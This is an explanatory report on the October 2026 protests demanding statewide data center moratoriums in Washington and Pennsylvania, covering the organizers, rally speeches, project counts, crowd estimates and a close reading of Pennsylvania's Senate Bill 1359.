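# The October 2026 protests for state data center moratoriums in Washington and Pennsylvania

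## What are data center moratoriums, and how did the demand reach these two states?

On October 4, 2026, more than 400 people at 19 locations in Washington State demanded a statewide halt to new data centers, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Amazon’s Walla Walla data center plan sparks tension between protesters, local officials* (2026). Two days later, advocacy groups rallied in the Capitol Rotunda in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and asked the Legislature and Governor Josh Shapiro for a halt there too, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Disgust, frustration, concern over data centers unleashed in Capitol* (2026).

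A data center moratorium bans approving or building data centers for a fixed time. A city or county can pass one for its own territory. A statewide moratorium is passed by the state legislature and binds every locality, including those that would welcome a data center. As of early December 2026, neither Washington nor Pennsylvania has a statewide moratorium.

### What a data center is, and how big

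A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store and process data. *Washington state grapples with the AI data center boom* (Giordano, 2026) describes a visit to one that the company Sabey runs in Quincy, a small town in central Washington. It has four halls of 40,000 square feet each, which hold rows of computers called servers. Fans push the hot air from the servers into side rooms, where water cools it. If the power fails, batteries can run a hall for a few minutes, and diesel generators stand by for longer outages. The tenants include banks, hospitals, airlines and streaming services, so a good part of the computing there has little to do with AI.

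Data center size is usually measured by electric power. An American home uses a little over a thousand watts on average over the year, so a steady demand of one megawatt (MW), or a million watts, equals that of roughly 800 homes. Sabey has spent 15 years building up its campus in Quincy, a town of 8,500 people. The campus now has five buildings and can draw up to 70 MW from the local utility, about as much as 56,000 homes use.

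AI has made the new ones much bigger. It runs on dense racks of specialized chips, and companies want as many of them as possible in one place. Microsoft says its three-building site at Malaga, also in central Washington, could draw 150 MW. Most of the new proposals in Pennsylvania are for 100 to 1,000 MW apiece, as Huangpu reported in *What’s next for data centers in Pa.?*

A data center can need far more electricity than a larger warehouse. The city of Arlington, Washington, relying on the developer Panattoni, said that a data center of about 1 million square feet could need more than 300 MW. Amazon's warehouse in Arlington has nearly three times that floor space and used about 5.2 MW on average over a year, according to utility records cited by HeraldNet. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller than the sixtyfold difference between these figures, because the first is a power requirement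 and the second is average use.

The industry calls very large data centers "hyperscale", which usually means a campus for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI that draws hundreds of megawatts. The law has no agreed cutoff. For example, the rules Shapiro set for data centers in August 2026 start at 25 MW, well below what most of the industry would call hyperscale.

### Moratoriums, bans and regulation

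Unlike a ban, a moratorium has an end date. Voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, approved what CoStar describes as probably the country's first successful ballot initiative to ban data centers permanently. CoStar also uses the word "ban" for a one-year halt in West Haven, Connecticut, so headlines don't reliably show which of the two a place has adopted.

Regulation lets construction continue under certain conditions. Washington's House Bill 2515, which failed in March 2026, would have required data centers to pay their own grid costs, follow protocols for cutting their power use, and publish sustainability reports, according to the law firm DWT (2026). Strict enough conditions can still stop a project. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), Shapiro's executive order of August 18 does not impose a moratorium but may act as one for projects that cannot meet its requirements.

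Many officials who vote for a moratorium see it as a step toward regulation. A Seattle councilmember who proposed that city's moratorium told Giordano that the land use code didn't define data centers, which left them largely unregulated, and that the city needed time to study them and write rules. Some campaigners want more. In Spokane County, Washington, Range Media found residents who wanted strong zoning restrictions, others who wanted data centers kept out of the county altogether, and others who wanted a public vote. The county commission eventually adopted a moratorium, which its majority had earlier ruled out.

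The people demanding a pause have quite different end points in mind. In Washington AI Resistance's *MORATORIUM NOW*, the organizers of Washington's protest asked for both "a moratorium and real regulation." In Pennsylvania, Huangpu reports, the national advocacy group Food & Water Watch was neutral on or opposed to the regulatory bills that the state House passed because it preferred a total moratorium.

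### Pennsylvania: a few sites running, hundreds of buildings proposed

Pennsylvania's data center boom began in early 2025, according to MoveOn's petition for the October rally, *Governor Shapiro, PA Legislators, Put the Brakes on Data Center Development*, which also criticizes closed-door negotiations. That June, Amazon announced that it would invest $20 billion in data centers in the state. Blackridge Research's *Pennsylvania Data Center Plans Face Delays* lists some later proposals, including the developer NorthPoint's plan for 1,400 acres in two Carbon County townships.

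Axios' *Pa. data center development powering through rising concerns* (2025) reported that a public tracker showed over two dozen proposals in Pennsylvania by December 2025. PA Environment Daily's *DEP Considering Permits For 17 A.I. Data Center Projects* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the state's Department of Environmental Protection was weighing permits for 17 AI data center projects and knew of 34 more whose developers had not yet applied. The two counts come from different sources, so they show only roughly that the number doubled in five months, but it is fairly clear that it rose.

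The most detailed current figures come from Cleanview, a commercial tracker that uses permits, utility filings and satellite images. It counts individual buildings and groups them into campuses. The table combines Cleanview's *Data centers in Pennsylvania* and *Data centers in Washington*.

| State | Campuses | Buildings operating | Under construction | Planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania (November 11, 2026) | 59 | 16 | 9 | 276 |
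| Washington (November 15, 2026) | 28 | 52 | 4 | 20 |

More than nine in ten of Pennsylvania's data center buildings are only planned. *Pennsylvania Energy, Manufacturing, and Data Center Development*, an industry document, lists roughly 182 MW of operating capacity in the state at the start of 2026, with 49 MW under construction and more than 7,196 MW announced. The ten largest operating campuses on Cleanview's list total 322 MW. A 100 MW cryptocurrency mine, which the industry document would have left out, probably accounts for most of the difference. By either count, developers have announced more than 20 times the capacity now operating.

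Announced data center capacities deserve some suspicion. In December 2025, Axios' *Pennsylvania carves out space in data center race* (2025) described a 3,000 MW facility that TECfusions was to open within months in Upper Burrell, in western Pennsylvania. Eleven months later, Cleanview lists TECfusions' Keystone Connect campus at 17 MW. The same Axios article says Pennsylvania "added" 2,400 MW of data center capacity in the year to March 2025. That figure must include planned capacity, since far less than that is operating.

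Counting projects by permits is a third method, and it gives the smallest numbers. In *Executive Order 2026-05 Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts*, a slide deck from the governor's office, Robinson lists 17 projects in active permitting and four with permits for their first phase. Another slide puts those counts at 20 and five. Robinson also lists 55 unconfirmed projects and notes that crowdsourced maps show over 100.

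Shapiro used the figure of five on August 18 and said no AI data centers were yet running in Pennsylvania, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026). Whether any were running depends on what counts as an AI data center. Amazon's Susquehanna campus in Luzerne County has 106 MW online. Cleanview does not label campuses as AI or non-AI, because most new ones can serve both AI and ordinary cloud computing.

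### Washington: twenty years in Quincy, and now Amazon

Washington began attracting data centers much earlier. Microsoft and other companies came to Quincy in 2006 for cheap hydropower and land. Giordano cites an estimate that the town now has 56 data centers, which makes it the 11th largest market in the country. The supply of power has since come to limit growth. One of Sabey's halls is empty until the company can find more electricity. At Malaga, the public utility generates far more hydropower than its customers need but will not sell the surplus to data centers, so Microsoft must bring in power from elsewhere.

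Counts for Washington vary too. Giordano gives about 126 "data centers and related facilities", citing the directory Baxtel, while Cleanview lists 76 buildings. Much of that gap may come from differing definitions, since some directories count separate rooms in one building as separate facilities. Cleanview's own figures also conflict, with 52 operating buildings in one place and 41 online in another.

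Amazon, which is based in Seattle, had no data centers of its own in Washington during this period. Its cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services, began building across the border in eastern Oregon about 15 years ago, according to OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). Stiffler (2026) reports in *Amazon plans its first data centers in Washington state* that the company now plans its first two Washington campuses, one in Walla Walla County and the other in the Tri-Cities, the urban area around Richland, Kennewick and Pasco.

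The Walla Walla County project is further along. Amazon arranged to buy land at the Wallula Gap Business Park in November 2024 under another name, and local people learned who the developer was only in early 2026 (Beaver, *Amazon works to stem data center fears at Burbank open house*, 2026). In February the port's commissioners unanimously approved a sale of about 554 acres for $36 million (Elkhorn Media Group, *Port of Walla Walla approves $36M land sale to Amazon*, 2026). The full plan is for 16 buildings in four phases, with the first due in 2029 and expansions through 2036. Baxtel's *Amazon* puts the cost at $4.8 billion. Cleanview lists the second phase at 300 MW. If the other phases are similar, the finished campus would draw about 1,200 MW, or 17 times the limit on Sabey's campus in Quincy.

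Amazon's application to the county is much smaller, covering three buildings on 134 acres. County officials have ruled it complete, which means only that they can process it. They had made no final decision as of September 1, according to Elkhorn Media Group's *Amazon’s proposed data center application deemed complete by Walla Walla County* (2026). The environmental review is even narrower. Earthjustice's *Amazon Attalia Campus SEPA Review* (2026), a July letter from lawyers for two groups that oppose the project, points out that the review covers only one data center, a security building and a water building. It argues that state law forbids splitting up a single project in this way. The review was still under way in mid-November, according to Focal News' *Walla Walla Residents Press Commissioners for Data Center Moratorium* (2026), though that is an unsigned report from a small outlet.

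The Tri-Cities project came to light after the protests, when Amazon confirmed to the city of West Richland on November 2 that it was the buyer in a $264 million deal for nearly 1,000 acres of ranch land. The site could hold up to 21 buildings, and nobody had yet filed a permit application, according to KIRO 7's *AWS emerges as buyer behind $264M West Richland data center land deal* (2026). Residents were already organizing through a Facebook group against data centers in the area, which urged its members to ask for a moratorium and had grown past 3,000 members, according to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business. Amazon's two campuses could total 37 buildings, more than the 20 that Cleanview lists as planned in the whole state, so the Washington row in the table probably understates what may be coming.

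### Where the demand came from, and why October

Food & Water Watch says in *PA Sen. Muth Introduces Comprehensive Bipartisan Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that it was the first organization to call for a nationwide data center moratorium, in October 2025. State bills followed within months. In Pennsylvania, Senator Katie Muth filed Senate Bill 1359 on May 29, 2026, to pause the siting and permitting of hyperscale data centers for three years. On June 23, Food & Water Watch bused supporters to the Capitol from three corners of the state, according to WPXI's *Western Pennsylvanians head to Harrisburg to support data center moratorium legislation* (2026).

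Local networks were growing at the same time. Environmental activist Karen Feridun started a Facebook group in January 2026 as she grew more curious about data centers (Young, 2026, *More data center proposals keep coming to Pennsylvania. So does the outcry*). Her name is also on the petition that called people to the Rotunda in October.

In Washington, campaigners turned to local governments after House Bill 2515 failed. By August, Seattle and ten other cities or counties had passed their own moratoriums. In October, protesters took the demand back to the state government.

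The legislative calendars explain much of the timing. Pennsylvania's General Assembly works in two-year sessions, and bills that have not passed by the end of a session lapse. The last session ended on November 30, 2026, which left eight weeks after the Rotunda rally to pass Senate Bill 1359. Both chambers were sitting on the day of the rally. The election was four weeks away, and the Altoona Mirror's *Protesters demand legislative action on data centers* (2026) reported that speakers urged Pennsylvanians to become more active in civic life. The bill did not pass, so its supporters will have to file a new one in the session that opens in January 2027.

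Washington's Legislature adjourned in March and does not open its next regular session until January 11, 2027, so there was no vote to influence in October. But the governor and legislators settle their proposals in autumn, and DWT had reported in May that a working group under Governor Bob Ferguson was expected to draft new data center legislation for 2027. On November 30, Ferguson announced a plan for regulation that did not include a moratorium. A coalition of environmental and economic justice groups is asking for a three-year halt to all new data center construction, according to *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026).

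## What happened at the October protests, and who organized them?

Both October protests demanded a state moratorium on data centers, but they took different forms. Small groups gathered across Washington on a Sunday, while protesters in Pennsylvania met in one room of the Capitol on a Tuesday. Both events were part of longer campaigns, and the complaints in each state ranged from electric bills to the effects of AI on society.

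### October 4: small gatherings across Washington

Washington AI Resistance, a network of activist groups, and its allies announced more than 20 events. According to KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026), the scheduled locations included Seattle, Tacoma, Olympia, Mountlake Terrace, Bainbridge Island, Spokane, Wenatchee, Walla Walla and Moses Lake. Seattle had four events, including ones at the University of Washington and the John Lewis Memorial Bridge. Wenatchee and Moses Lake are both a short drive from the data centers in Quincy.

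The protests went largely as planned. The Daily Chronicle reported 19 locations, so one or two events may not have taken place, though the newspaper counted locations rather than events. If total attendance was not far above the reported 400, the average gathering drew about 20 people.

That total probably came from the organizers, and nobody seems to have checked it independently. The story came from the Washington State Standard, a nonprofit news site. The reprint in North Country Now has a Walla Walla dateline, and a reporter there could not have counted the other 18 crowds.

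In Walla Walla County, where Amazon plans to build its campus, the reporter found palpable tension between opponents and local officials.

The organizers asked the state to pause construction until it had rules on the burdens data centers place on residents, communities and the environment, according to KIRO 7. The pause would have no fixed length. Washington AI Resistance went further in its own call to protest by seeking regulation of AI as well as data centers.

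One organizer described another purpose in Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* (2026), saying that wherever people resist the industry, more of them learn that "they are not powerless" and can influence what happens where they live. A campaign trying to grow beyond Seattle may have gained more from 19 gatherings of 20 people than from one gathering of 400.

### The network behind the day of action

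Washington AI Resistance is an umbrella for groups including the climate group 350 Seattle, the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, Troublemakers, and the Oil Gas Action Network, according to 350 Seattle's *Data Center Resistance*.

The network had its main success in Seattle. By 350 Seattle's account, developers had proposed five data centers in the city by April 2026, which together would have used a third of its electricity. Opponents sent more than 100,000 messages, and the City Council passed a one-year moratorium on June 9. (The number of people was probably much smaller than the number of messages, since an online form can send one person's complaint to every councilmember at once.)

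After the vote, the campaigners launched a manifesto about AI on the steps of City Hall, Common Dreams reported. The manifesto, Washington AI Resistance's *People's AI Bill of Rights*, calls the corporate race for AI an existential threat to communities, jobs and the future, and accuses technology billionaires of using campaign contributions to prevent regulation. It demands fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. These organizers, then, saw the fight over data centers as part of a larger one over AI.

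In its petition to legislators, *Washington State Needs a Data Center Moratorium!*, the Washington AI Resistance network first objects to rising demand for energy, pollution from fossil fuels, pressure on water supplies and higher electricity prices. It then raises lost jobs, social instability and the concentration of wealth.

A separate letter campaign on the website Action Network targeted Governor Ferguson. *Governor Ferguson, Stand with Washington Communities against Big Tech* notes that Washington is in the fourth year of a drought and that power costs are rising fast. It objects to the small nuclear reactors that it says technology companies plan to build. It also cites "friends in Olympia" as saying that Amazon has been in urgent talks with Ferguson about data centers. That is hearsay, but it shows how much of the distrust is about private dealings.

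### November and December: the demand becomes three years

On October 26, about three weeks after the day of action, the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper published an appeal by McNealy (2026), in *Take Action*, for a three-year moratorium, the same length as in Senator Muth's Pennsylvania bill. McNealy addressed the appeal to Ferguson and the Legislature, and cited water, Washington's clean energy goals and harm to communities.

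Opponents in Walla Walla were still appealing to their county government. Dozens of them packed a commissioners' meeting on November 9 and asked for a one-year moratorium, citing concerns about water, wildlife and a lack of openness, according to Focal News. The commissioners signaled that Amazon's project would go ahead under the existing zoning.

Two days later, the environmental justice organization Front and Centered argued for a statewide moratorium in KIRO 7's *Washington groups seek three-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Jamie Hearn said the group would work with lawmakers on a bill for the 2027 session. Hearn argued that air pollution and water scarcity matter, but that the greater problem is that they add to harms the same communities already suffer.

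Front and Centered based this on its July report. The group surveyed 30 communities and concluded that they have no energy or water to spare for very large data centers. It chose the communities most affected by data centers, so the survey doesn't show how the rest of the state is faring. Liz Emmens of Tri-Cities Data Center Watch raised a different problem, the constant low-frequency noise from data centers.

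The rally in Olympia followed on December 8, eight days after Ferguson announced his plan for regulation without a moratorium. A coalition of community groups gathered with signs on a lawn in front of the Capitol and renewed the call for a three-year halt (Banse, 2026, *Data center foes renew call for statewide moratorium at WA Capitol*).

Most of the detail comes from an unsigned Focal News article, *Washington Lawmakers, Community Groups Push for Three-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The Washington Data Center Moratorium Coalition led the rally just before a work session of the Senate's energy and environment committee. Community leaders came from Walla Walla, Spokane and Klickitat counties, all east of the Cascade mountains. Two newly elected state representatives, Jaelynn Scott and Kelabe Tewolde, also attended.

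The speakers gave several reasons for a statewide halt:

- Magnus Chandler of the Walla Walla Anti-Data Center League had driven 300 miles to be there, and spoke of harm to resources, democracy and the environment.
- Brittany Anderson of No AI Data Centers Spokane wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Companies should have to show that a development is safe, Anderson argued, instead of communities having to show that it has harmed them.
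- Guillermo Rogel, the political manager of Front and Centered, said that a statewide law would replace a patchwork of fights over individual sites.

The reports differ on what the halt would cover. Sundberg describes a moratorium on all new data center construction, while Banse says it would cover the approval and construction of new large data centers. According to Focal News, it would apply to new hyperscale data centers and the expansion of existing ones. The differences matter because the first version would stop a small data center for a hospital, and the third might stop Sabey from adding a building in Quincy. The coalition itself may not have decided what the halt would cover.

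Amazon responds to critics by saying its campuses will bring jobs, tax revenue and investment in the community, Stiffler reports. Industry supporters also argue that the country needs data centers to compete in AI.

### October 6: the Rotunda in Harrisburg

The Better Path Coalition led the Pennsylvania rally. The coalition is a grassroots group that campaigns for renewable energy and for policies that put public health first. Its co-founder, Karen Feridun, who started the Facebook group in January, was a lead organizer of the rally.

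The coalition had been pressing Shapiro since at least 2025. That year it prepared a statement disputing his claim that Pennsylvania was ready for AI, and more than 1,300 people and organizations signed it, according to a public comment by Feridun. The comment compares data centers to earlier petrochemical and hydrogen booms that the state pursued. On May 13, 2026, after several failed attempts to meet with the governor, the coalition and an allied group, No False Climate Solutions PA, held an online town hall. Breathe Project's *Statewide Data Center Town Hall* (2026) invited residents to speak for three minutes each.

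News reports described the October demand as a moratorium, but the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, a partner in the event, invited people to come and say no to data center development in Pennsylvania, and welcomed anyone opposed to data centers. Maya van Rossum, founder of Green Amendments for the Generations, told the crowd that their message to the data centers was to get out of their communities. Many of the people there would probably have accepted nothing less than a three-year pause.

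They were addressing a legislature that had not seriously discussed any significant data center bill since before July 12, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette. Lawmakers passed the state budget that day and then left Harrisburg for about two and a half months. Earlier on the day of the data center rally, another group had rallied on the steps outside the Capitol to ask for the legalization of "skill games", which resemble slot machines.

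Van Rossum said developers keep walking into communities and declaring that they have rights, which offends Pennsylvanians. Opponents claim their own right to clean air and pure water, which the state constitution recognizes. The Delaware Riverkeeper Network argues that the state cannot protect that right while hyperscale data centers proliferate. Shapiro's August executive order on data centers acknowledges the right in its preamble, as Feridun (2026) pointed out in a letter to him on August 26, so the dispute is over what the right requires.

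That letter also included questions about the order and a request for written answers by September 3. At the rally, Feridun criticized the order, telling the crowd that Shapiro's "guard rails" fell far short of the protection people need.

Feridun also accused the industry of blurring the difference between the smaller data centers Pennsylvania has had for years and the hyperscale ones developers now propose. Some of the new proposals would each draw more power than the state's ten largest operating campuses combined, which supports the distinction. The fact that the older sites have caused few problems is therefore weak evidence about the new ones, though the difference in size doesn't show that the new ones will be harmful.

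Stuart Day, a western Pennsylvania farmer and member of the group Ohio Valley Allies, objected to the word "cloud" as a euphemism for a mass of buildings, pipelines and transmission lines. Day called the rush to build them an "economic colonization of rural America."

Other speakers were more concerned with how the computers are used. Teofilo Reyes of Make the Road Pennsylvania said the federal government uses systems from the AI company Palantir to decide whom to detain. Reyes called for a halt to data centers so that the state would not become a testing ground for mass surveillance. Kevin Long, a Presbyterian minister, said that religious teaching values wisdom over intelligence.

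The organizers also used the rally to start a letter-writing campaign, with separate letters for different groups of constituents. The Altoona Mirror reported that artists could sign a letter about the effect of generative AI on their work, parents and guardians could sign one about the effects of data centers and AI on children, and health care workers had their own. Feridun said the letters would go to the governor, legislators and anyone else who makes decisions about data centers.

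Feridun worried that angry people who saw no alternative might not vote in November. The organizers hoped that writing letters to officials would also keep them engaged.

### The earlier rallies in Harrisburg

The October rally was at least the third against data centers at the Capitol that year. The first, on April 22, was also against deportation. According to Smith in *Pennsylvania groups rally in Harrisburg against data centers and deportation*, about 150 people from around 15 groups were due to take part. Mary Collier of Pennsylvania Stands Up said participants were meeting lawmakers to push for policies that protect residents, affordability and natural resources. Reyes's October speech also linked data centers to the treatment of immigrants.

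Food & Water Watch organized the June 23 rally to support Muth's bill for a three-year moratorium. Downard reports in *Group Calling For Data Center Moratorium Rallies In PA Capitol* that Shapiro's name came up more than anyone else's, mostly because he had welcomed Amazon's $20 billion investment.

Colby Wesner, who had fought an Amazon-related rezoning in Montour County, had requested details of the proposal under the state's public records law. Wesner said the records showed how "cozy" the administration was with Amazon and the rest of the industry. Shapiro had proposed conditions for developers, called the GRID standards, which were then voluntary. Wesner dismissed them as a publicity stunt.

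Megan McDonough, Food & Water Watch's state director, compared data centers to fracking, the drilling method that opened up Pennsylvania's natural gas more than a decade ago. The argument is that the new data centers need a lot of power, developers want gas-fired plants to supply it, and those plants will need more gas, which means more fracking near people's homes. The last step is probably the weakest, because gas for a Pennsylvania plant need not come from new Pennsylvania wells. But the state is one of the country's largest gas producers, so the worry is reasonable.

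Muth argued that communities suffer for generations when the government fails to ask hard questions at the start. As evidence, she said Pennsylvania has more Superfund sites, the polluted places on the federal cleanup list, than any other state. New Jersey has more, but Pennsylvania is near the top. She also said that ordinary customers subsidize the power lines built for data centers.

Several speakers warned Shapiro about the election. Sam Burleigh, also from Montour County, had voted for him and thought he had done some good, but said party would not matter on this issue. Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch likewise told Waging Nonviolence (2026) that the issue isn't partisan. Some Democrats had already written in Muth's name in the primary as a protest.

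Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, had by then called for a pause so that local governments could update their zoning, though she had earlier called the Amazon investment "great news". Both candidates had at one time welcomed the industry, which may help explain why Feridun worried in October about voters who saw no alternative.

In response to the June rally, Governor Shapiro's spokesperson, Rosie Lapowsky, told Downard that the Senate's Republican leaders had refused to act, that the administration was working with House Democrats on a package of bills, and that advocates should take their case to the Senate. Shapiro did not directly answer when asked whether he would consider a moratorium.

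### How many people came

None of the five events has a reliable independent count.

| Event | Lead organizer | Crowd | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrisburg, April 22 | About 15 groups | About 150 | Expected beforehand |
| Harrisburg, June 23 | Food & Water Watch | More than 180, or about 75 | The organizers; a gas industry newsletter |
| Washington, October 4 | Washington AI Resistance | More than 400 at 19 locations | News report, probably relying on the organizers |
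| Harrisburg, October 6 | Better Path Coalition | No figure | |
| Olympia, December 8 | Washington Data Center Moratorium Coalition | No figure | |

Only the June figures are openly disputed. Food & Water Watch's *180+ Impacted Residents Rally For Data Center Moratorium in Harrisburg, PA* (2026) gives "180+" in its headline but "hundreds" in its text. "Hundreds" may have been carried over from the publicity, since Haswell's *Hundreds of Pennsylvania Residents, Activists to Rally in Harrisburg* used it before the rally.

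Marcellus Drilling News' *PA Antis Rally in Harrisburg to Destroy Data Center Opportunities* (2026) gives the lower figure, "more likely about 75". The article is hostile throughout and presents the number as a guess. The organizers' figure is more specific, and because they bused people in, they would have had some idea how many they brought. The true number is probably nearer 180 than 75, though both sides had a reason to skew their counts.

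The Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported that an outpouring of disgust, frustration and concern filled the Rotunda on October 6. That description doesn't indicate how many people attended.

Even the highest of these figures is a tiny share of either state's population. The rallies are evidence that the campaigns are organized and can bring people out repeatedly, but they are a poor measure of what most residents think. Campaigners cite polls for that. In one cited by Food & Water Watch, 68% of Pennsylvania voters would oppose an AI data center in their own community. This doesn't measure support for stopping data centers statewide, since some people who would object to one nearby may be happy for another county to have it.

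### Complaints about the buildings and about AI

A moratorium would help more with complaints about the data centers themselves than with complaints about AI. A state can decide who pays for power lines or how much water a site may use, and a pause gives it time to write the rules. Halting construction would do much less about surveillance or lost jobs, since companies can run the same AI from data centers in other states.

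In Washington, the complaints about AI come mainly from the Seattle network. On its data center page, 350 Seattle objects to mass surveillance, mass layoffs, the theft of intellectual property, the use of personal data to set prices, and military uses of AI. East of the mountains, people talk more about local effects, such as those on water and wildlife near Walla Walla and noise in the Tri-Cities. The case the coalition took to Olympia in December was also mostly about the data centers themselves, especially their effects on the power grid, utility bills and water. That may reflect who was leading by then, or what the coalition thought legislators would listen to.

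Pennsylvania's campaign, by contrast, seems to have broadened. The June rally was overwhelmingly about electric bills, land, water, gas and secret deals. By October, the speakers and letters had added surveillance, artists' livelihoods and children. The lead organizers still talked mainly about the buildings and the governor, and some of the new themes came from others. Reyes and Long brought concerns from immigrant advocacy and the church. The shift may be smaller than it looks, since the April rally had already combined data centers with deportation.

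Some Pennsylvanians object to AI more than to data centers themselves. Sharmin Hossain, who attended a rally outside Senator John Fetterman's office in Philadelphia, said in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* that she and her friends were scared of AI and of how companies push it into every piece of technology they own. New rules on water or electric bills would do little to address those fears.

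The complaints about data centers also differ between the states, mostly because of geography. Gas is a major concern for campaigners in Pennsylvania, where people have lived with fracking for years. Washington's campaigners also mention fossil fuels and gas pipelines, but they focus more on drought and already oversubscribed rivers.

Opponents in both states complain about secrecy. Wesner had to file records requests to learn about the project in Montour County, and speakers at the June rally described deals that the public discovered only through such requests. In Walla Walla County, opponents object to Amazon's land deal under another name. According to Focal News, Washington's campaigners now want to ban nondisclosure agreements between developers and public agencies and require public reporting of how much electricity and water each data center uses.

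## What would a three-year statewide moratorium stop?

Campaigners in Washington have announced what they want but have no written bill, so for now the best guide to what a statewide moratorium would do is the text of Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 1359. It would have stopped nearly every large data center now proposed in Pennsylvania, however long ago the developer applied. It might also have stopped some small ones that nobody was protesting. The bill has lapsed, and its sponsor, Senator Katie Muth, could change the wording if she files it again.

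### Which data centers the Pennsylvania bill covers

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Statewide Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines a hyperscale data center as a retail electric customer's facility that mainly or exclusively handles electronic data and whose highest demand in a month is at least 20 MW. The threshold drops to 1 MW where the local utility's own peak load is below 2,500 MW.

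Most Pennsylvanians live in the territory of large utilities such as PECO and PPL, so the threshold would usually be 20 MW. The 1 MW threshold would apply in places like the part of Luzerne County that UGI serves. Treating small utilities differently makes some sense, because a 15 MW customer that would barely affect PECO could strain a system of a few hundred megawatts. But 1 MW is very low. It would be 0.04% of peak load for a utility just under the cutoff, while 20 MW would be 0.8% for a utility just above it.

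Lawmakers could raise the 20 MW threshold to 50 MW and still stop nearly all of the big proposals, since most are for at least 100 MW. Few existing campuses reach 20 MW. Apart from Amazon's Susquehanna campus and a cryptocurrency mine, the ten largest on Cleanview's list average under 15 MW. The 20 MW threshold therefore separates old data centers from new ones fairly well. The 1 MW threshold mostly adds small facilities that have little to do with the boom.

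Officials would have to count the load of a company's affiliates, and of any other company with the same owner, toward the threshold. This is presumably meant to stop a developer from splitting a campus among several small companies. But a separate clause already combines facilities at a single location, and the affiliate clause isn't limited to one location, or even to data centers. Read literally, it would classify almost any data center Amazon owns as hyperscale, because the power used by Amazon's warehouses would count too.

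The bill may also have a gap for large data centers. A company that built its own gas plant and took no power from a utility might argue that it was not a "retail electric customer." A court might well reject that argument, since the bill also covers power plants for data centers, but some developer would probably try it.

### What officials would have to refuse

The moratorium would start as soon as the bill became law and last 36 months. It would stop the "development or permitting" of new hyperscale data centers and the expansion of existing ones. Smaller data centers also could not expand past the hyperscale threshold.

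The bill also covers infrastructure that a hyperscale data center requires, such as new power plants and transmission lines. Opponents in Pennsylvania fear new gas plants and high-voltage lines as much as the data centers themselves. This provision would be easy to apply to a gas plant next to a data center campus. It would be harder to apply to a regional transmission line that might serve both a data center and 50,000 homes, because the bill has no test for deciding which of them the line is for.

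During the moratorium, state agencies and municipalities could not accept or approve applications for data centers, "regardless of when the application was or is received." That clause is probably the most important in Senate Bill 1359, because without it developers could file applications during the months a legislature takes to pass a bill. Seattle's moratorium halts applications for data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes (about 20 MW), according to *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), a Seattle Times opinion piece against the measure. But two large projects entered the permitting process just before it took effect, as Krieg (2026) reported in *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center*.

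The bill has no exemptions, so neither a hospital nor a developer who promised to use little water or pay for every power line could ask for a waiver. By contrast, one of the proposals for local pauses includes a hardship waiver and leaves existing approvals in place.

The state attorney general could sue to enforce the moratorium, and any approval that a state agency or municipality gave in violation of it would be void. The bill sets no fines and gives residents no new right to sue, though they could presumably challenge an illegal permit through an ordinary appeal.

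### What would happen to a 300 MW campus, and to a 2 MW data center

If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, its effect on a company planning a campus of three 100 MW buildings in PPL's territory would depend on how far along the company was.

| Project on July 1, 2027 | Effect of the bill until July 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| 300 MW campus, no application filed | Nobody could accept an application |
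| 300 MW campus, application filed but undecided | Nobody could approve it |
| 300 MW campus, fully permitted, with one building running and one half built | The first building keeps running; the second probably cannot open; the third probably cannot start |
| 2 MW data center, large utility | Probably allowed, unless its owner's other facilities bring the total to 20 MW |
| 2 MW data center, small utility | Stopped |

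If the company had not yet filed, it could still buy land and negotiate for power, but it could not apply until July 2030. Other developers would be waiting too, so local officials could receive many applications in the same week.

Under Pennsylvania's planning code, a development plan counts as approved if the municipality misses its deadline to decide, usually 90 days. Senate Bill 1359 would forbid the municipality to approve a data center plan but does not suspend the deadline for undecided applications, so a developer could argue that its plan was approved by default. A court would probably not let the developer build on that basis, but the sponsors could avoid the argument by adding a sentence that suspends the deadline. In May, 17 AI data center projects were awaiting state permits, so quite a few developers could be in this position.

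The partly built campus is the hardest case. The bill would not revoke permits or shut down a data center already running. But it would bar approvals for the "commencement of operation" of a data center, so the company could not get any permit it still needed to open the second building. It is less clear whether workers could finish the building during the moratorium, because the bill would halt "development" without defining the word. The company would almost certainly sue, having spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a building the state had approved.

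Few Pennsylvania projects have gotten that far, so for most planned buildings the bill would simply delay the application or the decision.

In a small utility's territory, the bill would treat the 2 MW data center as hyperscale, although it would be an ordinary small one. NCRC's *The Local Costs of the AI Boom* describes small data centers as having 500 to 2,000 servers and drawing about 1 to 5 MW. One might hold a hospital's records or run a county's 911 dispatch system, the kinds of uses that the Seattle Times piece says people forget when they think of data centers as AI.

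Even in PPL's territory, the data center might not be exempt if its owner were a large hospital chain, because the hospitals' own electricity use could push the total past 20 MW. The clause that forbids officials to approve applications also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to "a data center", not a hyperscale one, so read literally it covers every data center in the state. Courts usually avoid readings that make other parts of a law pointless, and this one would make the thresholds pointless. But a cautious township might still refuse the application, because its approval would be void if a court did read the clause literally.

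### Washington's version is still only a demand

Nobody had published a moratorium bill for Washington by December 9. The coalition behind the demand has more than 100 member organizations (Ford, 2026, *More regulation, end tax breaks*). Guillermo Rogel of Front and Centered, one of its leading groups, said at the December rally that the coalition hoped to pass the measure in the House and Senate and was looking forward to talking with the governor's office, Focal News reported.

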